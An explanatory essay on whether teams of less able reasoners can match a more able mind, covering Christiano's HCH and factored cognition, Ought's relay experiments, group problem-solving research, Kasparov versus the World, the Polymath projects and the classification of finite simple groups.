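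The research organisation Ought called this approach factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* asks you to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question while being able to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you get its answer immediately. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the second level alone provides 2,500 hours of thinking, which is more than a working year. A third level would provide 250,000 hours.

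Christiano calls the unlimited version HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. In a stronger version, the copies can also message one another and share an external memory.

Here is a small tree for a question in real analysis, using the earlier example of functions with a moving peak.

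- Hugh's question: do the functions nx/(1 + n²x²) converge uniformly to 0 on [0, 1]?
  - Hugh asks a copy: what is the largest value of nx/(1 + n²x²) when x is between 0 and 1?
    - That copy writes t for nx and asks another: what is the largest value of t/(1 + t²)?
    - The second copy answers: ½, when t = 1.
  - The first copy answers: ½, when x = 1/n, whatever n is.
- Hugh concludes: no, because the largest gap stays at ½ instead of shrinking to 0.

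The second copy needs only school algebra, and neither copy has to know what uniform convergence is. But Hugh has to know to ask about the largest gap. If he asks whether the functions shrink to 0 at every x, he will get the correct answer, "yes", and wrongly conclude that the convergence is uniform. Having more copies check the answer wouldn't help, because the answer is right. He could also ask what uniform convergence means, but he might misread the definition.

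### The universality threshold

Christiano suspects that reasoners above some threshold of ability are universal, meaning that with enough time, or a large enough tree, they could in principle answer anything a smarter mind could. He thinks chimpanzees fall below the threshold and most humans are above some such level. This view also contains a hard requirement, but most people would meet it, and any ability beyond it would only save time.

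One argument for a low threshold uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ from 180 to 120 multiplies the time needed by 100. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in two billion years (2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100).

That is less absurd than it sounds if the work can be divided. The seventh level of Ought's tree would contain 10¹⁴ copies, which, working 15 minutes each, could together do nearly three billion years of thinking. Everyone now alive could together do two billion years of thinking in three months.

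But the argument assumes the exchange rates, which are what the dispute is about. Someone who believes in hard requirements would say that at some point on the scale, no amount of extra time makes up for the difference in ability. The argument is also about one person who remembers two billion years of work, so it doesn't show that 10¹⁴ people who each start afresh could do the same.

Christiano's *Capability amplification* defines an "obstruction" as a way of dividing all possible reasoners into a lower and an upper group, such that no arrangement of reasoners from the lower group can match anyone in the upper group. An obstruction is close to a hard requirement. In Christiano's example, a person hears a string of 0s and 1s, one digit a second, and then replies 0 or 1 according to a pattern that exists only in that person's brain. Copies of the person who each last 60 seconds can never find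 the reply to a string of 61 digits, because no copy can hear the whole string and the replies to shorter strings reveal nothing about it.

Whether this matters depends on what the skill is for. Nobody needs a random pattern, but an experienced mathematician's sense that an argument is going nowhere might work similarly, if it comes only from having the whole argument in mind.

Christiano's hardest example is writing a good textbook on general relativity. Suppose that Hugh has never encountered calculus, that each copy of him lasts one day, and that nobody could teach him general relativity in a day. Together, the copies would have to explain the theory correctly, although none of them understood it. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem".

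### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, used a similar case as an objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined agents who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of a day, and then stop existing. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about curvature. He chose this method because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for an engineer to use, whereas you can explain a second derivative as acceleration. He also doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

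The only way Yudkowsky could see for such agents to succeed was to carry out the steps of a more intelligent program without understanding it, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. His main worry was safety, since well-meaning people can't steer a calculation they don't understand. For an organisation that only wants the result, the bigger difficulty is that somebody would have to supply the program.

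Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties, and that a tree could do no better than one person with unlimited time to think. But he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time, and thought that experiments could settle the disagreement.

In the comments, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist thinking for a year. The sceptic thought they plausibly could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or 190 years in total, could match one scientist with a week. Someone with a week could spend a day or two learning what earlier scientists had found and still have time to add to it, while someone with ten minutes couldn't.

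If catching up takes longer than a shift, nobody adds anything, however many people take part. Less able people probably take longer to catch up, so a shift that is long enough for a strong team may be too short for a weak one. The minimum ability needed therefore depends on the length of the shift, and a longer shift lowers it. Most employees stay for years, so workers who each stay for ten minutes are a poor model of a real organisation.

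Christiano also suggested that a group could replace a flash of insight by generating a huge number of proposals and evaluating each one, and that the evaluation might itself divide into small parts. As in the search calculation, this works only if there aren't too many proposals and the group can recognise a good one. On difficult concepts, he argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise, and that intuition only lets them reach the same conclusions faster. That may be true of calculus now, but someone had to formalise it before people could distribute it.

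In 2018, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation, and hoped for convincing demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked two years later, he replied that they had not appeared and that progress was "much slower than I had hoped".

### What ordinary organisations show

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in a deliberately one-sided rant, that people who have worked at a company with more than a dozen staff already know that humans are bad at dividing up intellectual problems. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not much law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract.

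He is probably right about the contract, but the owner and the lawyer can still write one that neither could have written alone. The example shows that splitting knowledge between two people has a drawback, which is compatible with a soft requirement.

An engineer who replied to Wentworth gave a better example. Ten people can design a more complex device than any of them could alone, but in the engineer's experience they have to explain things to one another constantly, until their understanding of the project overlaps heavily. The best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers wouldn't find, and a chip problem might disappear once someone realises that the customer needs something slightly different. The engineer thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time on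 it.

Wentworth conceded that some work divides well, such as work on assembly lines and in competitive markets with many interchangeable products. He was also more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. But he claimed that people can't divide problems in general, and that a project with many subproblems fails if even one can't be divided.

Markets are an exception because nobody has to plan how all the work is divided. A firm that makes screws can sell them to companies whose products it knows nothing about, since buyers can tell whether a screw fits. Other people can likewise check and use a lemma, but until somebody has an outline of the proof, nobody knows which lemmas it needs.

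The writer Wei Dai objected that human organisations are a misleading comparison, because their members have conflicting interests. Economists explain much of the waste in firms and markets by people pursuing their own ends, for example by claiming credit for other people's work. Copies of one well-meaning person wouldn't have this problem. (Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but for other reasons.)

Wentworth answered that working out who deserves credit is hard even when nobody cheats. If a hundred people contribute to a project that succeeds, somebody has to identify which contributions helped to know what to do next. He had worked at startups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

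Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. After that they spent far less time negotiating, although nobody had been dishonest before. Each person could now see from the price how much a risk mattered to everyone else, which they couldn't learn from good intentions alone.

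Wentworth also thought that persuasive mistakes would spread up a tree of honest people. Somebody far down might ignore the question and argue convincingly that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Each person above passes on whatever seems most important, so the most persuasive messages get furthest, whether or not they are true. If the bottom level had a million people and one in 100,000 of them made a mistake that convinced everyone above them, ten such mistakes would reach the top.

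Dai's objection weakens the evidence from companies, because nobody knows how much of their trouble comes from conflicting interests. But the argument about persuasive mistakes depends on people being unable to tell a good argument from a merely convincing one, not on conflicting interests. In mathematics, a formal proof checker can make that distinction for them once the argument is a complete proof, but it can't identify which half-finished ideas are worth pursuing.

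### Relay programming

Ought tested the idea with people. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes Mosaic, a web app for building question trees, and Relay, a short exploratory project. Relay didn't impose a tree, because Ought wanted to see how people would choose to divide problems.

In relay programming, the first participant received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. After a few minutes, they had to stop and leave notes in a shared document for the next person, who did the same. One participant remembered having ten minutes, while Wentworth thought it was about five.

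In the original proposal for the game, the puzzle was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting the original. The smallest with exactly three is 41,063,625, or 345³, whose digits can be rearranged to make two other cubes. The proposer was 75% confident of solving the puzzle alone in five hours, but expected to make little progress in ten minutes.

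Before anyone had played, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person. For the cubes puzzle, that would mean over 250 hours of work, or at least 1,500 people with ten minutes each. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was more feasible, but he also thought the fifth person might ignore the notes and work out the answer.

Something like that seems to have happened. A participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, that people spent their time catching up or repeating earlier work, and that eventually one person would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. The participant said it was usually the same person. If this account is right, the relay had become a disjunctive task, in which a team does as well as its best member.

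Another participant, commenting on *solving math problems by relay*, described opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. This participant made the most progress when the notes contained a specific request. In one puzzle about prime numbers, someone earlier in the relay had split off the task of writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which this participant could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

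The experiment is decent evidence that people with little practice and a few minutes each are bad at dividing puzzles. It is weak evidence for a hard intelligence requirement, because the participants were short of time, and many could presumably have solved the puzzles alone in a few hours. A fair test would need people who would fail even with plenty of time. The relay also passed work from one person to the next, so participants couldn't send out several questions and combine the answers, as Hugh can.

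### From finding answers to checking them

Ought then turned to using small steps to evaluate arguments. Its January 2020 report, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, describes experiments in which people judged structured arguments about movie reviews piece by piece. Christiano had recommended studying a similar problem, how to evaluate experts' arguments quickly, because he thought it contained most of the same difficulties.

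By 2022 Ought was publishing software and a tutorial for dividing tasks among calls to language models. Earlier tests of the language model GPT-3 had already shown how much a ready-made division can help. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* reports GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic problems with nested brackets. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% right working in steps and 15% answering directly. With three levels, it got 17% right in steps and under 2% directly. Accuracy fell with depth because every step has to be right, but working in steps gave a larger relative advantage on the deeper problems. The brackets already mark the parts of each problem, so GPT-3 didn't have to work out where to divide it.

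## Do human groups outperform their best member?

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals on puzzles for about a century. Beating the average individual is weak evidence that working together helps, because a group of four has four chances to include a good solver. It is fairer to compare a group with the best of the same number of people working alone.

### Shaw's puzzles

The river-crossing puzzles that Lorge and Solomon analysed came from Marjorie Shaw's 1932 experiment with a social psychology class. Her third puzzle was a Tower of Hanoi with three disks. Across all three puzzles, the five groups of four succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts, and the 21 students who worked alone succeeded in 5 of 63.

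As Lorge and Solomon point out, two groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none. No individual solved more than one. The groups' advantage therefore came from three groups, and their 15 attempts are much weaker evidence than attempts by 15 separate groups would have been.

Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong, but none of the five groups of four did. This could happen without any special benefit from discussion. If 8 people in 21 can find the first move, a random group of four has an 85% chance of including at least one of them, and there is a 45% chance that all five groups do.

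AI Impacts reports that no individual or group solved the last two problems in Shaw's experiment. We would expect this result if those problems had a hard intelligence requirement, but with so few groups it could easily have been bad luck. If five groups tried each problem, as in the first half of the experiment, all five would fail about 5% of the time on a problem that 45% of such groups could solve.

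Group members could still catch each other's mistakes on those two problems, even though none of them could solve either one. Most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

In other early experiments, groups mostly did better too. In a 1952 study of the game twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In 1938 Robert Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Perhaps this is because a solver can check each answer against its clue, while somebody making a crossword has to choose words that all fit together.

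### Letters and numbers

Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, produced the best evidence that groups can beat their best member. In his letters-to-numbers problems, a hidden code matches ten letters to the digits 0 to 9. On each trial, solvers write a sum in letters, receive the answer in letters, and propose a hypothesis, such as "A is 3". They then learn whether it is right.

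A simple sum such as A + B reveals little. But adding all ten letters always gives 45, so if the answer comes back as "GB", G must be 4 and B must be 5. B + B is then 10, which reveals the letters for 1 and 0, so two sums have identified four letters. Inventing the trick takes some thought, but anyone who can add can see that it works.

Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, compared individuals with groups of two to five on puzzles in which letters stand for digits (760 students took part, according to the magazine The Psychologist). Groups of three, four and five used more complex equations and needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. Groups of three also beat pairs, but a fourth or fifth member made no difference. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006)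 likewise found that groups of three beat the best of three individuals at cryptarithmetic, another puzzle of this kind.

These experiments show that a group can sometimes do better than its best member. They don't rule out hard intelligence requirements, because individuals could also solve the problems, and the experiments measured how many trials were needed.

Groups did less well when the right answer was harder to prove. In rule induction, another of Laughlin's tasks, people try to work out a rule about playing cards from examples that fit it and examples that don't. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups were as good as the best individual at rejecting hypotheses that the evidence ruled out, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct one.

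The difference makes sense. If somebody proposes "all diamonds" when the five of clubs is already known to fit the correct rule, anyone can refute the proposal by pointing to that card. But if "all diamonds" and "all red cards" both fit everything seen so far, the member who favours the right one can't yet prove it.

Laughlin concluded that the number of members who must know the correct answer before a group adopts it depends on how easily they can demonstrate that it is correct. One may be enough for a puzzle whose answer is obvious once somebody says it, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". According to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, other problems tend to need two, because a lone member with the right answer needs someone's support. If nobody can demonstrate that an answer is correct, a majority may have to favor it before the group adopts it.

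The table shows how much this matters for a group of five whose members find the answer independently.

| Correct members needed | Group succeeds if each member has a 20% chance | Group succeeds if each member has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 92% |
| Two | 26% | 66% |
| Three | 6% | 32% |

If a group adopts the right answer only when at least three members have found it, the group does worse than one person working alone. If two are enough, adding people still helps, and a group of twenty whose members each have a 20% chance of finding the answer would succeed 93% of the time.

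### Is there a group IQ?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a single factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and one factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in their scores. This factor had a correlation of 0.52 with how well the groups later played draughts against a computer.

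The members' intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. The group factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Its correlation with social sensitivity, which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, was somewhat higher, at 0.26. Groups also did better when members took more equal turns to speak. But even social sensitivity accounted for only about 7% of the variation between groups.

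Woolley's team found the factor again in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), where it explained 49% of the variation in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated only by text. But other researchers had trouble reproducing it. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes research that did not find it in online groups.

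In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the original data along with several other samples. They argued that the factor explained little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks, and that it could have arisen because some groups didn't try. If one group in ten made so little effort that it scored two standard deviations lower on every task, scores on otherwise uncorrelated tasks would have a correlation of about 0.26.

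Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta also published a challenge in 2017, based on three studies with 312 people. They found that members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, compared with Woolley's 0.15. Such a large gap probably reflects differences in tests and statistical methods as well as chance.

Two meta-analyses in 2021 did not settle whether groups have a general factor of collective intelligence. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for such a factor, and reported that how well a group worked together predicted the factor better than the members' individual skill did. Rowe and colleagues covered 19 samples in *g versus c* and found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every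 independent attempt had partly or completely failed.

Newer studies give more weight to individual ability. *High-performing teams* (2024) found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, scores on the eyes test or the share of women in a group. It also cites earlier meta-analyses in which group performance correlated with members' average intelligence (0.31) and average conscientiousness (0.14). *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), a study of pairs, recommends equal parts of cognitive ability and confidence, with only "a pinch" of social sensitivity. It also criticises the eyes test because most people may score too high for it to tell them apart.

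The claim that members' intelligence hardly matters therefore looks weak. It is still unclear whether a group factor exists, but failures to find one outside Woolley's circle are a reason for doubt.

### Were the tasks hard enough?

None of the collective intelligence studies could have detected a hard intelligence requirement. They used tasks such as brainstorming and negotiation, which have no obvious level of ability below which everyone fails, because almost anyone can contribute something.

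The groups were also too similar in average ability, which makes its effect harder to see. If IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the averages of random groups of four have a standard deviation of only 7.5. Only about one random group of four in 1,600 would consist entirely of people with IQs below 85, and such groups would be even rarer among university students. So a low correlation between ability and success in these groups is almost no evidence about a group whose members are all far below what a task requires.

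Shaw's experiment comes closer, because no individual solved the missionaries puzzle but some groups did. Some of the individuals might have solved it with more time, though. Her last two problems were hard enough, but too few groups tried them.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's strongest chess player, played a four-month game against a team that anyone could join over the internet and that chose its moves by vote. He won in 62 moves. The game was very close, although people sometimes cite the result to show that a crowd can't match a genius.

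Each side had about a day per move. Four players aged 14 to 19 acted as coaches and recommended moves for the World, which played the move with the most votes. Microsoft, which hosted the game, counted more than three million visitors from over 75 countries. Marko and Haworth's *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999) puts the number of voters at about 5,000 and estimates that 90 to 95% of them saw only the coaches' recommendations. Much of the analysis came from 10 to 20 people on the game's bulletin board.

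The most important coach was Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. On move 10 the World played a queen move that nobody had tried in a recorded game. In Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999), she explains that she found it on an old pocket chess set, checked it with two grandmasters who trained her, and wrote to another coach that she would recommend it. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

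Krush then collected the bulletin board's ideas into a tree of possible continuations, with the objections to each, so others could see which lines had failed and didn't have to repeat the work. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other coaches all disagreed with her. On move 18 her choice won by 43% to 35% against a move the other three had recommended. On move 26 her choice won by less than half a percentage point.

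The team improved on what Krush would have done alone. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman suggested the World's 15th move. On the 16th, Krush was concentrating on other ideas until the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman found a mistake in her analysis and persuaded her to look at the move the World eventually played. On move 19, the bulletin board in turn found a flaw in the analysis of Khalifman's chess school and chose a different move.

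Kasparov had to work hard. The Independent's *Games* column reported during the game that he and his helpers had spent more than 100 hours on it, and that he thought the middlegame could have gone either way. He described it as "one of the hardest matches" he had played. In a closing statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chess Team Quits Kasparov Internet Game*, he called it "a phenomenal middle game, a crazy human endgame". He admitted afterwards that he had been reading the World's bulletin board, which let him see his opponents' plans.

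After 53 moves each, the World could still have drawn, but it made the losing mistake of advancing a pawn on move 54. Marko and Haworth report that even then the forced checkmate was 83 moves away, and that Kasparov didn't find the winning route when he analysed the game straight afterwards.

Many players blamed the defeat on a missed email instead. Krush's recommendation for move 58 arrived too late for Microsoft to post it, and a weaker move won the vote by 49% to 44%. But her move would have lost too. Kenneth Regan, who wrote the commentary with her, gives the analysis in *Proving the Draw^H^H^H^H Win After 58...Qf5*. (The "^H" marks are a programmer's joke for backspaces, as if to delete the word "Draw".)

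Krush herself recommended the losing pawn move on move 54. Étienne Bacrot, another of the coaches, had recommended a queen move that would have drawn, and the other two had suggested a queen move that would also have drawn. Krush was relying partly on computer analysis of positions with fewer pieces. Thousands of voters had benefited from her judgement by then and had good reason to trust her, so they followed her mistake too.

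### How strong was the World?

The World had help from several grandmasters, so it would be wrong to describe it as thousands of ordinary players who nearly drew with Kasparov. One helper, Khalifman, won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during the game. (Kasparov had broken with FIDE and didn't take part.) Three years earlier, internet voters had lost easily to another champion, Anatoly Karpov. Microsoft added the coaches because it feared another rout.

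Chess programs also helped the World, but they probably weren't why the game was so close. Kasparov used them too, and in the queen endgame the programs of the time gave the World worthless suggestions. No complete computer solution existed for a position with that many pieces.

The game also doesn't show that the World was better than its best member. Khalifman's rating was roughly 200 points below Kasparov's. By the standard rating formula, a player 200 points weaker scores 24% on average, counting a draw as half a point, so a narrow loss by Khalifman alone would not have been surprising. A player 400 points weaker, closer to Krush's level, scores 9%. A proper comparison would have covered many games and given Khalifman the same computers and time per move.

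The game is an even weaker test of whether there is a hard intelligence requirement, because everyone who did the serious analysis was already good at chess. It does suggest that a team can come close to beating an opponent who is stronger than any of its members. People rated well below Kasparov divided up the continuations to examine, and they could often show one another why a move failed by giving the reply that refuted it.

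### Recognising a good proposal

Laughlin and his colleague Alan Ellis argued in 1986 that a group can demonstrate an answer only under four conditions.

- The members agree on the system of ideas to use, such as algebra.
- They have enough information to solve the problem.
- Those who can't solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution.
- Those who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

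Laughlin and Ellis regarded mathematics as the clearest example of a subject where people can demonstrate that their answers are correct. Most people can follow a solution in school algebra that they would not have found themselves. Demonstration is harder among beginners in real analysis, who often misread the statements being proved. They fail the third condition, which is that members without the answer can recognize a correct one, so one member with a correct proof may not be enough to convince the group.

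*The more the merrier* (2018), which combined the answers of people who had worked separately, warns that larger groups may make worse decisions when correct answers are hard to recognise. Even groups in which most members already knew the right answer got it wrong 21% of the time in Thorndike's 1938 research, according to Collins's *Group deliberation*.

Groups are also bad at working out whom to believe. According to the Oregon notes, members tend to split the time equally, whatever their competence, and confident or high-status people have more influence without being right more often. Nate Meikle, who studies group decisions at the University of Kansas, adds that people may care more about pleasing their boss than about being right. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), a summary of his work, reports that groups make better decisions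 when members can show that their own proposals are correct and recognise when other people's are.

Piatek-Jimenez's six students suggest how this might go in analysis. Only one still correctly read the false statement that some whole number M is bigger than 1/k for every positive k. That student would probably have lost a vote, but could have asked the others to name their M. If they said 100, the student could answer with k = 1/200, which makes 1/k equal to 200. A small enough k rules out any other M in the same way. Someone who couldn't have thought of this answer could still check it with a calculator.

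## What do assistants and co-authors add in research?

The people who analysed the Kasparov game with Irina Krush checked lines of play that she could have checked herself with more time, and they also found good moves that she had missed. Someone who believes in hard intelligence requirements would expect less able colleagues to give a researcher plenty of help with checking but little help with finding ideas the researcher had missed.

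### The surgical team

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had led development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described a "surgical team" of programmers and support staff organised around one capable worker. The idea came from Harlan Mills, also of IBM. The "surgeon" designs, writes and tests the program and drafts its documentation. An administrator handles money and staff, and an editor polishes the documentation. Each of these two has a secretary. A clerk keeps the records, a toolsmith builds software tools, a tester devises test cases, and a "language lawyer" knows the programming language's obscure features.

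The ninth helper, the copilot, can do any part of the surgeon's job but has less experience. The copilot discusses the design, knows all the code and can take over if something happens to the surgeon. So the copilot is a second capable worker, and only the other eight are assistants.

Brooks liked this arrangement because it gives a program one consistent design. Two programmers who split a job as equals have to negotiate wherever their parts meet, and may settle on a compromise that neither would have chosen.

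Brooks also saw that one such team was too small for the biggest jobs. OS/360 had taken about 5,000 person-years. Even if each member of a ten-person team were seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, and the reduced communication in so small a team gave another factor of seven, the team would need 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years. For big systems, he wanted one person or a very small group to design the whole and many teams to build the parts.

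### A limit on the speed-up

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to people. If a fraction s of the work must pass through one mind and n helpers divide the rest evenly, the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If s is 40%, the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5, however many helpers there are. Running several projects at once doesn't raise this limit, because a leader who still has to do 40% of each project can finish at most 2.5 times as many as they could alone.

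Helpers also need instructions. The last column of the table assumes that briefing each helper takes the leader 1% of the time needed to do the whole job alone.

| Helpers | Speed-up if briefing takes no time | Speed-up if each briefing takes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2.11 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| 60 | 2.44 | 0.99 |

With briefing included, eight helpers are about the best number, and with sixty the leader would have done slightly better alone.

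Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but a better leader can also reduce the helpers' share. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that skill compounds, since a plan with twice as many steps, each taking twice as long, takes four times as long overall. The essay gives the example of two cyclists who start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. To find the fly's total distance, a leader could ask helpers to work out each leg (12 miles, then 2.4, then 0.48 and so on) and add them up, but a leader who notices that the cyclists meet after an hour can answer "15 miles" without helpers.

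The essay also argues that a team of AIs would never have to wait for one uniquely knowledgeable member, because somebody could copy that member. Copying helps if one mind has to do the 40% only because nobody else has the skill, but not if each step of the 40% has to wait for the one before.

On very long projects, helpers can make new results possible just by speeding up a capable worker, even if they contribute no ideas. A project that would take one person 75 years is longer than a working life, but it takes 30 years if helpers make the work 2.5 times as fast.

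### Polymath

In 2009 Timothy Gowers tested whether many people could work together to solve a research problem that didn't split naturally into parts. He invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem by posting short, unfinished thoughts as comments. He hoped nobody would have to think very hard, because the thinking would be spread across many people.

The theorem is about strings of symbols. Replacing both stars in a pattern such as \*3\*2 with 1, then with 2, then with 3 gives 1312, 2322 and 3332, which form a "line". The theorem's first difficult case says that if the strings are long enough, any collection containing a fixed share of them, however small, must include a line. The largest share you can take without completing a line falls slowly at first. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), which the group published under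 the name Polymath, gives it as 6 of the 9 strings of length two and 450 of the 729 strings of length six. The theorem had been proved by 1991, but the only proof used advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one.

Gowers started the discussion with 38 observations of his own. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, who followed the project, reports in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"* that 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments in 37 days. By then, Gowers was confident that they had a proof. The original goal was to try one approach to the case with three symbols, but the group proved the full theorem using a different approach.

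The decisive ideas seem to have come from a small group. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reports that six people did most of the work, all professional mathematicians, including Terence Tao, who like Gowers has won a Fields Medal. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but he said the number settled down to a handful, "all of whom I knew personally" (quoted in Nielsen 2009, *The Polymath project*). Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, a sociological study, found that Gowers's and Tao's running assessments influenced the direction of the research especially strongly.

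The other contributors also helped. Nielsen counted 23 people with notable contributions on the project's timeline, and Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) found that almost everyone had written something highly influential. But the readers of Gowers's blog were far from a random sample of the public. Even Barany, who had undergraduate training in mathematics, didn't think he could have contributed much.

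Most people dropped out once the group had found a promising approach. Rehmeyer (2010) explains in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* that taking part then required understanding the big picture of the proof. Ryan O'Donnell, a computer scientist who stayed, said that making even minor suggestions took him four or five hours of thought a day. This fits the view that somebody has to hold the whole problem in mind, but it doesn't show that the people who left couldn't have done so. Boris Bukh, for example, made important early contributions but stopped after a few days because the project took too much time and he felt he was duplicating others' work.

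Gowers also blamed the blog format, which lists comments in order of time and makes it hard for newcomers to find a manageable piece of the problem. He imagined a tree of web pages, similar to Hugh's tree of questions, where everybody would work on local questions and a proof would emerge "without anybody taking a global view". The project, later called Polymath1, didn't work like that, and afterwards Gowers said he wasn't sure he believed in the original idea of a super-brain.

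Collaboration clearly added speed. Gowers compared working in the group to driving a car instead of pushing it. A mathematician working alone can spend weeks on a calculation before discovering why it was bound to fail, whereas in a group somebody else may see the reason at once. But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how long Gowers and Tao would have taken by themselves.

### Later Polymath projects

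*A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) studied five Polymath projects that led to published papers. In four of the five, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. They wrote more when more occasional contributors were taking part, and a single post by an occasional contributor could turn the discussion in a new direction.

Visitors may have stimulated the core, but these results don't establish that, because a project that is going well probably both attracts visitors and keeps the core busy. Gargiulo and colleagues also measured innovation by vocabulary. A post scored highly if it used different mathematical terms from earlier posts and later posts repeated them, whether or not the idea was good.

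A better comparison is between research and problems that people already know how to solve. Tao ran some "mini-polymaths" on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues found that fewer people did most of the work on the research problems than on the Olympiad ones. We would expect this if research required more ability, but research projects also last much longer, so stamina could explain it.

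Kloumann and colleagues also asked applied mathematics graduate students to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The students did about as well as simple computer models based on features such as a comment's wording. So even people with considerable mathematical training may have trouble recognising an important step in work they didn't take part in. This would make it harder for a team to succeed by making many guesses and keeping the promising ones.

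### A proof that nobody could have written alone

The classification of finite simple groups is a much bigger example of shared work. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. All other finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

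About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups in several hundred articles, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s. The articles fill at least 10,000 pages, so one person would have to finish at least 250 pages of proof every year to write them in a forty-year career. A single early result took two exceptional mathematicians, Walter Feit and John Thompson, 255 pages to prove.

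No member of this team could have done the whole task alone, so an organisation can get further in pure mathematics than its best member could. The proof divided well because the theorem splits into cases. One specialist could deal with groups of a certain kind and pass on a precise result, which others could use without reading its proof. But the specialists were all strong mathematicians, and they had a plan for dividing the problem. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein laid out a 16-step programme for finishing the proof, when many of his colleagues thought the end was a long way off.

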